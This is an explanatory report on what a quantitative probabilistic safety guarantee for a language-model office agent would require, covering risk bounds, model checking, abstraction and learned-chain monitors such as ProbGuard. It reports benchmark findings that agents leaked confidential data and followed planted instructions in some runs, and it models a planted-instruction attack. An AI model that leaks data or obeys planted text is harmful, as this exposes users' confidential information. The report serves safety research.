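# What a quantitative probabilistic safety guarantee for a language model agent would require

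## What a probabilistic safety guarantee states

A probabilistic safety guarantee for an AI agent is a claim that the probability of the agent doing something unsafe is below a stated number, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Engineers make comparable claims about aircraft and nuclear power plants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for making them about AI so that a society can set a required level of safety and hold developers to it. This practice has barely begun for agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on specifying and enforcing agent safety, recommends claims of the form "the agent violates the policy with probability less than ε", but found only one study in its collection that treats safety probabilistically.

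### The agent, the run and the environment

An agent is a language model together with the program that lets it call tools, read the results and continue over many steps. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the first instruction to the end. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) breaks a run into steps. At each step, the model receives everything written so far and produces a response, which may include a tool call. The tool's output is added to the text the model reads at the next step. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects a run: users, files, websites, tools, attackers and other agents.

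For example, an office agent might read an employee's mail and files and send messages for the employee. It must never send a confidential file to an unauthorised person. Doing so even once is an unsafe event, and the whole run then counts as unsafe, whatever the agent does afterwards.

Failures of this sort are easy to produce in tests. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models access to simulated business systems such as Salesforce and Slack. In 249 of 2,304 answered runs, the model sent sensitive data to the wrong audience or would have if the test software had not blocked the message. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that collect material from simulated mail, chats and meetings and pass it on to a recipient. The agents disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending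 on the model. Both papers used tasks designed to induce leaks, so neither result estimates how often an office agent leaks in ordinary use.

### The full form of the claim

Written out in full, a guarantee has this form:

> Given a list of assumptions, and with confidence 1−δ, the probability of an unsafe event within T steps is at most ε when a given agent runs in environment E on tasks drawn from distribution D.

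For the office agent, D might be the mix of requests one company's staff made last quarter, and E might be the company's mail and file servers with their current permissions. T might be a limit of 300 tool calls, ε might be one in 1,000, and 1−δ might be 95%.

The claim covers one agent, meaning one model with its settings and the program around it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of a set of software tasks inside one program and 34.9% inside another. Those are success rates, but there is no obvious reason a leak rate would vary less between programs. A guarantee for "the model" alone doesn't specify which of these agents it covers.

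The task distribution D is the relative frequency with which different tasks and circumstances reach the agent. Sadon and colleagues counted violations of every kind, from false claims to leaks, and found that the counts depended heavily on the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra committed violations in none of 18 runs on refunds and orders, but in 12 of 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 committed them in 12 of the 18 runs on refunds and orders, but in only 3 of the 36 on confidential material. Which model is safer therefore depends on the tasks a company gives it, and "the probability of an unsafe event" has no definite value until D is specified.

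A bound also applies only to the environment in which the agent was tested. A mailbox that receives mail from strangers differs from one that only colleagues can write to, because strangers can plant instructions in the text the agent reads. Models followed planted text in 266 of the runs just described. If a company tests its agent on the closed mailbox and then opens that mailbox to the public, it has no bound for the open one.

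The limit T matters because an unsafe event cannot be undone, so the probability that one has occurred can only rise as the run goes on. If the chance of a leak at each step, given none so far, is one in 100,000, the chance of a leak is about 0.3% over 300 steps and about 26% over 30,000. A bound without a time limit is either unfinished or a claim about runs of any length, which is very strong.

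The unsafe event needs to be defined with equal care. Fu and colleagues report that GPT-5 disclosed 11.2% of the sensitive items and disclosed at least one such item in 27.8% of the cases. Reading the first figure as the risk per run would understate that risk by more than a factor of two. The definition must also specify whether attempts count. Sadon and colleagues counted a blocked message as a disclosure because the model had tried to send it. A company that trusts its mail filter could count only messages that arrive, but then the filter is part of E and the guarantee depends on it.

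Without the list of assumptions, nobody can tell when the guarantee has lapsed. Suppose the bound assumes that file permissions stay as they were in March. If an administrator changes them in June while reorganising folders, the guarantee no longer holds, and the company won't notice unless someone wrote that assumption down.

Researchers often use shorter forms. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) describes one with three numbers, in which a contract on the agent's behaviour holds with probability at least p, with confidence 1−δ, over windows of k steps. The p corresponds to 1−ε, and k replaces T. The triple omits the tasks and environment, so a reader has to find them elsewhere before using the numbers.

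### The risk bound and the confidence

Readers easily confuse ε with δ, since both are small probabilities in the same sentence. The risk bound ε applies to the agent's runs, while δ is the rate at which the testing is permitted to produce false bounds.

Take ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. If the bound is true, at most one run in 1,000 is unsafe on average, so unsafe runs can still happen. The value of δ limits how often the testing procedure produces a false bound. If 100 companies each tested their own agent with the same statistical procedure and met its assumptions, on average at most five would get a false bound. At those companies, the true probability of an unsafe run would be above the published number, perhaps slightly and perhaps by a lot. The "95% confidence" therefore describes how reliably the procedure gives a true bound, not the share of runs that are safe.

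*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports an experiment that involves both the risk target and δ, the permitted rate of false certificates. With δ set at 0.20, one of its methods issued 89 certificates that a model's risk on some task was below a target. Three were false, or 3.4%, compared with the 20% allowed. Two of the false certificates had a risk target of 5% and the third had a target of 20%, but the permitted rate of false certificates did not depend on the target.

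δ applies to every use of the procedure, including those whose results nobody publishes. Suppose 100 developers have agents that all exceed the limit, the test wrongly passes 5% of such agents, and only the developers whose agents pass announce it. Every announced guarantee is then false, even though the procedure worked as designed. A single company has the same problem if it tests many versions and ships whichever one passes. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying a language model's output, addresses this by dividing δ among the configurations under test, so that the chance of certifying any unsafe one is at most δ.

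The letter ε can also denote a margin of error. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, an estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1−δ over the sampling. *ProbGuard* (2025), which predicts unsafe behaviour from a model learned on an agent's runs, proves a guarantee of this kind. If the estimated risk is 0.2% and ε is one percentage point, the lowest risk bound the guarantee supports is 1.2%.

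### Where the chance comes from

An agent may handle a request safely once and leak information when given the same request again. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on distinguishing real improvements in agents from noise, names three sources of randomness in an evaluation: the choice of tasks, the model's decoding and the environment.

Decoding is the step in which software chooses a language model's next token, a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software should always take the most likely token. Even so, when Bjarnason and colleagues evaluated Qwen3-32B ten times on the same 500 tasks at temperature 0, the share it solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute the variation to rounding, parallel computation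 and the batching of requests on the machines that run the model, as well as to the environment.

The environment also adds randomness. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists slow connections, rate limits and unstable responses from outside services. In the office, a file search may time out and lead the agent to use the wrong document, or a new message may arrive halfway through the run.

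Then there are the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe an evaluation as two draws, first a task and then a run on that task, with the environment's randomness inside the second draw. Carried over to safety, the probability that a guarantee has to bound is an average:

$$p = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

D(x) is the share of task x in the distribution, and p(x) is the probability that a run on that task is unsafe. Milletarì and Kundu give an example that uses the probability of success instead. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that makes up three quarters of the work, and with probability 0.8 on the remaining quarter, has an overall success probability of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the shares were swapped, the same agent would score 0.65. Repeating the test tasks more often measures each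 p(x) more precisely but, as they point out, cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

A bound for one fixed prompt therefore covers much less than a bound for a deployment. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the single-prompt case exactly. It fixes a prompt and a maximum length, and a checker labels each output harmful or harmless, on the condition that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. The only remaining randomness is in the model's choice of words. Suppose the office agent leaks with probability one in a billion when an employee asks it to circulate an agenda, and with probability 1% when the employee asks it to send a client "the latest contract papers". If one request in 1,000 is a contract request, the deployment risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the risk for the agenda prompt.

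*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for both single prompts and a distribution of prompts. For a single prompt, its program explores the model's possible responses, starting with the most likely, and adds up their probabilities. The resulting bounds are certain, with no δ. The paper then samples prompts from a distribution of adversarial contexts, so its conclusions about that distribution carry a confidence level. For every model and task tested, it concludes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of those contexts are risky.

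A limit on the share of risky tasks also limits the overall probability that a run is unsafe. If at most 1% of tasks have an unsafe probability above one in 1,000, then the overall probability is at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the riskiest 1% of tasks, whose unsafe probability could be as high as 1.

### From one run to a million

A risk of one in a million per run matters because agents run very often. In September 2026, GitHub, the largest host of software code, counted 110 million proposed code changes that began with an AI agent's draft, or more than three and a half million a day, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur many times among a billion users.

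With a million runs a day and a probability of one in a million per run, the expected number of unsafe events is one a day. The probability of at least one on a given day, if the runs are independent, is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

| Probability per run | Expected events per day, at a million runs | Chance of at least one in a day, if runs are independent |
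|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The figures in the last column assume independence, but those in the middle column do not, since expected numbers add up either way. Suppose that leaks come only from a fault in the staff directory, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and causes 1,000 leaks that day. The long-run average is still one leak a day, but 999 days in 1,000 pass without any. A company that plans for about one leak every day would be badly prepared for the day with 1,000.

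At a million runs a day, a company that will accept one expected leak a year needs a leak probability per run below about 2.7 in a billion. The confidence in the bound does not average out over the fleet, because if the bound is false, it is false for every run on every day.

### Two routes to a number

One way to obtain ε is to compute it on a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings. The simplest model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the present state. For the office agent, the states could be "no confidential file opened", "confidential file opened", "file sent to an authorised person" and "file sent to an unauthorised person". A Markov decision process adds a choice of action in each state, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. This is useful when nobody knows what a user or attacker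 will do and the calculation has to allow for the worst. In probabilistic model checking, an algorithm computes the probability of ever reaching the forbidden state in such a model.

Four states are a drastic simplification of an office. Abstraction means mapping every possible situation, with its particular messages and folders, onto a few states that keep only what seems relevant to safety.

The other way is to run the agent to completion many times, have a judge (a person, a program or another model) decide which runs were unsafe, and use a statistical formula to turn the count into a bound. This requires no knowledge of the agent's inner workings.

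Computing a guarantee from a model assumes that somebody knows the environment well enough to write down its probabilities, and that a finite set of states captures everything that matters. Sampling assumes that the test runs are independent and represent the tasks and circumstances of deployment. Both methods need a reliable way to decide what was unsafe. All of these assumptions are doubtful for the office agent. Strangers write to its mailbox, its situation at any moment includes pages of free text, its runs may share folders, next quarter's requests will differ from last quarter's, and two managers may disagree about whether a recipient was authorised.

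## Computing the probability from a known model

Probabilistic model checking requires a complete list of the office agent's states and the probability of each move between them, but no test runs. The two tools mentioned most often are PRISM and Storm, and Storm also reads models written in PRISM's language. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as three steps: building the model, checking it against a property, and extracting diagnostic information, such as which choices produce the worst result.

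### A chain with four states

Suppose the office agent is always in one of four states. In Reading, it works through ordinary mail and files. In Holding, it has a confidential file open. Done means the run ended without a leak, and Leak means a confidential file went to an unauthorised person. A run that enters Done or Leak stays there. The probabilities below are invented.

| From | To Reading | To Holding | To Done | To Leak |
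|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Holding | 0.7 | 0 | 0.298 | 0.002 |

The modeller also labels states so that the program can identify the ones that matter. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives "pii_exposed" (personal data exposed) as an example label for an agent's states. Here the labels are "leak" and "done".

The requirement then has to be written as a formula. The usual language is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, designed for statements such as "at least 98% of requests get a response within two seconds". For the office agent, the formula could be

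$$P_{\le 0.001}(\lozenge\,\text{leak})$$

The diamond means "eventually", so the formula requires the probability of ever reaching a leak to be at most 0.001. Writing $\lozenge^{\le 300}$ instead limits the claim to 300 steps, the value of T in the full guarantee.

PCTL also has an "until" operator:

$$P_{\ge 0.999}(\neg\text{leak}\ U\ \text{done})$$

This formula requires the agent to finish without leaking anything along the way, with probability at least 0.999. An agent that rereads the same message forever satisfies the first formula but violates this one. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses an until formula for a simulated taxi. The taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never have less than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger.

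### Solving for the leak probability

Let $x_R$ be the probability of ever reaching Leak from Reading, and $x_H$ the same probability from Holding. From Leak itself the probability is 1, and from Done it is 0. For any other state, it is the average of the probabilities at the next states, weighted by how likely each move is:

$$x_R = 0.1\,x_H + 0.9\cdot 0$$
$$x_H = 0.7\,x_R + 0.298\cdot 0 + 0.002\cdot 1$$

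Putting the second equation into the first gives $x_R = 0.07\,x_R + 0.0002$, and so

$$x_R = \frac{0.0002}{0.93} \approx 0.000215,$$

or about 2.15 leaks in 10,000 runs. The agent meets the requirement of 0.001. The 0.0002 is the chance that the agent opens a confidential file and leaks it straight away. Dividing by 0.93 adds the later occasions, since with probability 0.07 the agent opens a file, goes back to Reading and starts again.

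A chain of any size works the same way, with one equation for each state:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

Before solving the equations, the program must set $x$ to 0 in every state from which a leak is impossible. Otherwise the equation for Done would be $x_D = x_D$, which is true of any number. With those values set, the equations have exactly one solution, a standard result that Katoen (2018) uses as a starting point in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*.

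With a step limit, the program applies the same averages once per step. In the example, the leak probability is 2 in 10,000 within two steps and 2.14 in 10,000 within four. Removing the limit barely raises the probability here, because nearly every run ends quickly.

For large models, the tools usually approximate the solution by starting from zero and recomputing the averages until the values settle. Storm's default precision is one in a million. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, the computed probability of winning a board game fell from 0.63 to 0.58. A company that needs a risk bound of a few in a billion should keep the numerical error much smaller than that.

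### Choices without probabilities

The figure of 0.002 assumes a known mix of incoming mail. In a Markov decision process, the modeller can instead leave it open whether a stranger has planted an instruction in the next message. Suppose that in Holding the agent reads either ordinary mail, with the probabilities above, or a planted instruction, which raises the leak probability to 0.05 and lowers the probability of Done to 0.25. The equation for Holding becomes

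$$x_H = \max\{\,0.7\,x_R + 0.002,\;\; 0.7\,x_R + 0.05\,\}$$

and the result from Reading is 0.005/0.93, or about 54 in 10,000. The agent now fails the requirement. This bound holds however often the stranger attacks, but only for the attack in the model. A different trick that leaks more often is outside it.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the maximum is taken over all policies, including those that use information no stranger has, such as whether a confidential file is currently open. The maximum may therefore be higher than any real attacker could achieve, which makes the bound looser but still true. Tightening the bound by limiting what the chooser can observe is difficult, and in general the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Volk and colleagues did this for a variant of their game, and the best winning probability fell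 only from 0.666 to 0.660.

The modeller could also leave the agent's choice of actions unspecified, and the result would then hold for any language model. But if the agent can send an open file to anyone, then under the worst policy it leaks every file it opens, and the maximum probability from Reading is 10%. To get a lower number, the modeller has to know how this particular agent behaves.

When the agent's behaviour is known, it turns the decision process back into a chain. If the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

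$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared this calculation with a shortcut that assumes the agent always takes its most probable action. In a climbing game with falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, but the full calculation gave 1 for the same trained player. A language model agent normally samples its tokens at random too, so a guarantee that assumes it always takes its most probable action may be badly wrong for the agent a company deploys.

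### Probabilities known only within a range

Exact probabilities are rarely available. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call the requirement to know them "often prohibitive in practice". An interval Markov model replaces each probability with a lower and upper limit, and the calculation returns the best and worst results within those limits.

Suppose the leak probability in Holding is between 0.001 and 0.004, and the probability of moving to Done changes so that the total is still 1. The probability of an eventual leak starting from Reading is then between 0.0001/0.93 and 0.0004/0.93, or about 1.1 to 4.3 in 10,000. Even the worst case meets the requirement of 0.001, so the company doesn't need to know the exact leak probability in Holding.

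When several probabilities in a state have ranges, the program must find the worst combination that still adds up to 1. It gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state. In the Holding state, the lower limits are 0.7 for Reading, 0.296 for Done and 0.001 for Leak. These add up to 0.997, and the remaining 0.003 goes to Leak. The bound also holds if the leak probability drifts during a run, as long as it stays within its range.

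Some of the ranges matter much more than others. With a leak probability of 0.002, changing the probability of returning from Holding to Reading from 0.6 to 0.8 would only move the answer between 2.13 and 2.17 in 10,000. If the agent opened confidential files with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the answer would more than double, to 4.65 in 10,000. A company with limited time should therefore measure how often the agent opens such files and how often it then leaks them.

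Small errors can also build up over a long run. The game in Volk and colleagues' tutorial lasts more than 20 rounds on average. When they replaced the 1/6 probability of each die face with a range of 5/36 to 7/36, the best winning probability went from 0.63 to a range of 0.43 to 0.80. Such ranges must be estimated, for instance from counts of the agent's own runs, and the computed bound is only as reliable as those estimates.

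### When a simplified model gives a true bound

A more faithful model of the office would quickly become too large. If its states recorded only which of 30 files the agent had opened, it would already have more than a billion states. *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik, 2024) calls this growth "state space explosion". Its method starts with very coarse groups of states and splits them only where the calculation requires it.

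Grouping states is safe only if the abstraction is sound, meaning that the computed maximum is never below the real probability. To achieve this, the abstraction has to over-approximate: it must cover everything the real system can do, and may also include behaviour that never occurs. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the conditions:

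- Every real starting situation belongs to some abstract starting state.
- If an action takes one real situation to another, the same action in the model leads to an abstract state that contains the second situation.
- An abstract state counts as a failure if any situation in it is a failure.
- If situations in the same abstract state lead to different behaviour, the model offers a choice between the behaviours, and the calculation takes the worst.

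Under these conditions, for a real situation $s$ inside an abstract state $\hat{s}$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\lozenge^{\le k}\text{fail}) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits^{\max}_{\hat{s}}(\lozenge^{\le k}\text{fail}).$$

The argument is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the inequality holds because every real failure lies in an abstract failure state. With one more step, it still holds because every real next situation lies in an abstract state whose computed risk is at least as high as the situation's real risk, and taking the maximum over choices can only raise the computed risk.

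The four-state chain breaks these conditions in two ways. Suppose that 95% of the situations in Holding are routine, with a leak probability of 0.001, and that in the other 5% the recipient's address is ambiguous and the leak probability is 0.021. The average is 0.002, which matches the table, but the resulting answer of 2.15 in 10,000 is correct only for that mix. A sound abstraction would allow for the worst situation at every visit, which gives a bound of 22.6 in 10,000. This is about ten times higher, but it holds for any mix of the two situations.

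The other problem is that the chain doesn't record what the agent has already read. An agent that goes from Holding back to Reading is in the same state as at the start, where a leak is impossible. A real agent still has the confidential text in its context and might paste a paragraph into a later message. The original equations leave out this risk, so even an exact solution would not reveal it. The modeller would have to split Reading into two states, one before the agent has seen anything confidential and one after. If the agent leaks with probability 0.001 each time it is in the later state (and finishes correspondingly less often), the computed probability of a leak rises from 2.15 to 2.90 in 10,000.

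### Learned controllers

MOSAIC, the method in Bacci and Parker's 2020 paper, applied sound abstraction to small neural networks trained to control machines. One network kept a pendulum upright and another balanced a pole on a moving cart. The equations of motion were known exactly, and the only randomness was a fault that made an action happen twice with probability 0.2.

The pendulum's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so MOSAIC groups them into boxes, each covering a range of both. For each box, it computes limits on the network's output. If the limits show that the network picks the same action everywhere in the box, MOSAIC works out which box that action leads to. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again. PRISM then computes the maximum failure probability on the finished model, and MOSAIC further splits the starting boxes with high bounds to get a more precise answer.

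It found starting positions for the pendulum with a failure bound of zero, and found more of them after 50 rounds of splitting. But the guarantees covered only seven time steps. The pendulum's state is just two numbers and the cart's is four, yet the analysis needed about 225,000 abstract states and 50 minutes for the pendulum, and about 75,000 states and 30 minutes for the cart. The office agent, by contrast, had a limit of 300 tool calls, and its state includes pages of text.

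*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to networks that choose their actions at random. The action probabilities vary within an abstract state, so the model uses intervals instead of single probabilities. Within a three-hour limit, the extended method could usually check runs of at most 6 to 20 steps, depending on the task.

The results also show how much a bound can depend on the abstraction. In one task, a controller has to keep a ball bouncing. With rectangular abstract states, the bound on the probability of failure was 0.63. With eight-sided states, it was 0 and took three more minutes to compute. Both bounds are correct, but the first is too loose to be useful. A high bound from a sound abstraction therefore doesn't show that a controller is dangerous, since the abstraction may be too coarse.

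Even a precise result applies only to the model. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of a trained policy for maintaining a network of bridges, reports a failure probability of 3.55%. It describes this as an exact guarantee for the modelled bridges. The probability may be different for real bridges if they don't decay at the modelled rates.

### Language models as memoryless policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applied probabilistic model checking directly to language models, using three small tasks written in PRISM's language. In Taxi, the language model drives on a grid and must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. In Stock Market, it buys and sells shares and must not go bankrupt.

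Their program starts in the first state, describes it in a prompt and asks the language model for an action. It looks up the states that action can lead to, adds them to the chain, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more. Storm then computes the probability of failure. The program uses only the language model's answers, so the method works for a model of any size. The researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer.

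They tested five small models on a local computer and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the task itself). The table gives the computed probability of failure.

| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
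| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The finished chains had between 4 and 691 states. In Taxi, each language model's chain had as many transitions as states, so every state had a single successor. There was only one possible run, so the computed probability could only be 0 or 1.

Mistral's policy avoids the holes in Frozen Lake by never leaving the top row of the grid, which gives it a zero, the best-looking result in the table. Its chain had only four states, and any route from the start to the goal crosses at least seven squares, so the policy can never reach the goal. An "until" formula would have shown this, but the "eventually" formula that Gross and colleagues used could not.

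These were weak models even for 2025. Newer ones do much better on the same kind of task, though in a different role. Gross had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write the weights of small neural networks, which acted as the policies. Storm checked the networks on Frozen Lake, Stock Market and a taxi task with passengers, in models of up to 16,496 states. In all 18 runs, the first network written reached the highest possible probability of success.

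The same experiments show why it isn't enough to count how often a policy picks an optimal action. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with certainty, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result. Another network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states and satisfied the fuel requirement with probability 0. Checking one property also gave no assurance about a slightly longer task, since two of the six networks that always completed two jobs never completed a third.

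Three features of the tasks made it possible to verify language models. The environment was fully specified, including the probability of every result of every action. The state (for example, a position and a fuel level), or as much of it as the task needed, fit into a short prompt. The model had no memory, so one query per state was enough to know what it would do there.

The office agent has none of these. Nobody has a table of what colleagues and strangers will write next. Its situation includes the contents of mailboxes and folders. It also remembers what it has read, so what it does with a file may depend on a message it read 40 steps earlier.

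One formal way around the memory problem is to define the state as the entire transcript of the run so far, so that the next step depends only on the present state. But Suilen and colleagues point out that a history-dependent policy produces a chain with infinitely many states. Limiting the length of the run makes the number finite, but still far too large to compute with. If each tool call could return just 100 different results, there would be 10^20 possible transcripts after ten calls. Llama 3.2 took about one second per state on Stock Market, and at that speed even a billion states would take more than 30 years.

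## Learning a finite model from the agent's own runs

A company can estimate a table of probabilities for an office by recording what its agent does, since no such table already exists. A program reduces each moment of a recorded run to the answers to a few yes/no questions, called predicates, and each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often the agent moved from one state to another, turns the counts into probabilities, and passes the resulting chain to a model checker.

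### Counting transitions

For the office agent, three predicates reproduce the four-state chain: "a confidential file is open", "a confidential file has gone to an unauthorised person" and "the run has ended". Suppose the company records 10,000 runs and gets these (invented) counts.

| From | To Reading | To Holding | To Done | To Leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 1,080 | 9,676 | 0 | 10,756 |
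| Holding | 756 | 0 | 322 | 2 | 1,080 |

Each estimate is a count divided by its row total, so the probability of moving from Holding to Leak is 2/1,080, or about 0.00185. Solving the chain's equations gives a probability of exactly 2 in 10,000 of reaching Leak from Reading, which is the same as the share of recorded runs that leaked.

This always happens when every run starts in the same state and continues to its end, and the estimates come from plain counts. Every visit to a state is either the start of a run or an arrival from some other state, so the recorded visits already satisfy the chain's equations. The chain therefore adds nothing to what the company knows about the overall risk, but it does give the risk at each stage. The probability of an eventual leak from Holding is about 20 in 10,000, ten times the risk at the start. A monitoring program could use that figure to decide when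 to interrupt the agent.

Plain counts have a problem with rare events. If none of the 1,080 visits to Holding had ended in a leak, the estimate would be zero and the model checker would report leaks as impossible. Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a small number α to the count of every transition that could happen:

$$\hat P(s,t)=\frac{n_{st}+\alpha}{n_s+k_s\,\alpha}$$

Here $n_{st}$ is the number of moves from $s$ to $t$, $n_s$ is the number of moves out of $s$, and $k_s$ is the number of possible next states. With no recorded leaks, the estimated leak probability in Holding is 1/1,083, or about 9 in 10,000, if α = 1, and about 0.9 in 10,000 if α = 0.1. The analyst's choice of α therefore largely determines the estimated probability of an event that no recorded run contains.

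### Hand-made and learned states

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that learns a Markov decision process while the agent works. The actions are the agent's tool calls, and the probabilities describe what follows each call. A developer uses a configuration file to list the states and the properties to check, and adds a function call that logs each transition. A background program updates the transition counts, runs the model checker Storm at intervals, and can raise an alert when a probability crosses a limit.

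The example is RepairAgent, a language model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "Understand the bug", "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug". In the learned model, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code with probability 75% and looks for similar function calls with probability 25%. Storm can then compute, for instance, the highest probability that the agent never writes a fix. This proof of concept shows that the parts work together, but it does not show that the computed probabilities match the agent's later behavior. Koohestani also names the hand-made states as a limitation.

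Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, replaced the hand-made states with a decision tree learned from recorded runs. Each branch of the tree asks a question about the agent's situation, such as whether it has written any files yet, and each leaf is a state. To choose a question, the program measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next:

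$$\text{gain}=H(B)-\sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{|B|}\,H(B_b)$$

$B$ is the set of recorded moments at a branch, $B_b$ contains those with answer $b$, and $H$ is the entropy of the next tool call, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the office agent next reads a file in half of the moments and sends a message in the other half, so the entropy is one bit. If the agent sends exactly when a draft exists, the question "is there a draft?" removes all the uncertainty, so its gain is one bit.

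This criterion is a poor fit for leaks. When the agent is about to send a message, the next tool call is the same whether or not the recipient is authorised. A question about the recipient therefore has zero gain, and the tree would leave safe and unsafe messages in the same state. The prototype also can't yet build questions from the meaning of text, which makes up most of an office agent's situation.

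TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Koohestani and colleagues have designed a version of this method for probabilistic models but left its implementation to later work. In their design, if Storm finds a path that violates the property, the program checks whether any recorded run followed it. If none did, the path may exist only because a state merges different situations, and the program splits that state. The method would need careful use, because a path missing from the records may be a real but rare failure.

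The prototype was tested on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary runs of randomised file operations and 1,000 runs containing deliberate anomalies. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. The test did not cover estimating the probability of harm.

The prototype's two probability queries don't provide a safety bound either. They return the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. The model leaves the choice of tool open, so both results are for the best possible choices, not the ones the agent makes. A bound on risk requires the highest probability of failure, or a chain that includes the agent's actual choices.

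### ProbGuard

Wang and Sun (2025) went further in *Pro2Guard*, which they later renamed ProbGuard, and attached a statistical guarantee to the learned chain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* classified 38 studies, of which 13 rest on temporal logic and only ProbGuard is probabilistic. The survey slightly understates how much such work exists, since repeating its search turned up ten earlier papers it had missed, including AgentGuard.

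ProbGuard randomly samples tasks and environments, records the agent's runs, and learns a smoothed Markov chain from them. While the agent works, ProbGuard identifies the agent's current state and looks up the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from there. If the probability exceeds a limit, ProbGuard can stop the agent, ask the user, or prompt the model again, explaining the danger and asking it to reconsider.

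In one example, a simulated household robot must not run a microwave with a fork inside. Two predicates, "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on", give four states, plus one for the end of the task. The learned probability of reaching the unsafe combination is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. With the limit set at 0.05, ProbGuard intervenes before the microwave is on. With so few states, ProbGuard can compute every risk in advance, and each check takes about 5 to 29 milliseconds.

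The developer also has to specify which transitions are possible. Smoothing then gives some probability to every transition marked as possible, even if it never occurred in the records, and none to the rest. The algorithm as first published also discards any recorded transition that the developer marked as impossible. Suppose the developer of the office agent assumed that it could leak only while a confidential file was open. If the agent closed the file and later pasted a paragraph from memory, the algorithm would leave that recorded leak out of its counts.

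### How many runs the guarantee requires

ProbGuard's PAC guarantee holds with a margin of error ε only if all the transition probabilities are accurate and small errors in them do not grow into a large error in the result.

A small error in an estimated transition probability can grow into a large error in the computed risk. For example, an agent might check an inbox repeatedly. At each check it leaks with probability 0.001, finishes safely with probability 0.001, and otherwise keeps waiting. Its chance of eventually leaking is one half. If the estimate of the leak probability is 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the computed risk falls to one third, so an error of 0.0005 in one transition probability changes the result by about 17 percentage points.

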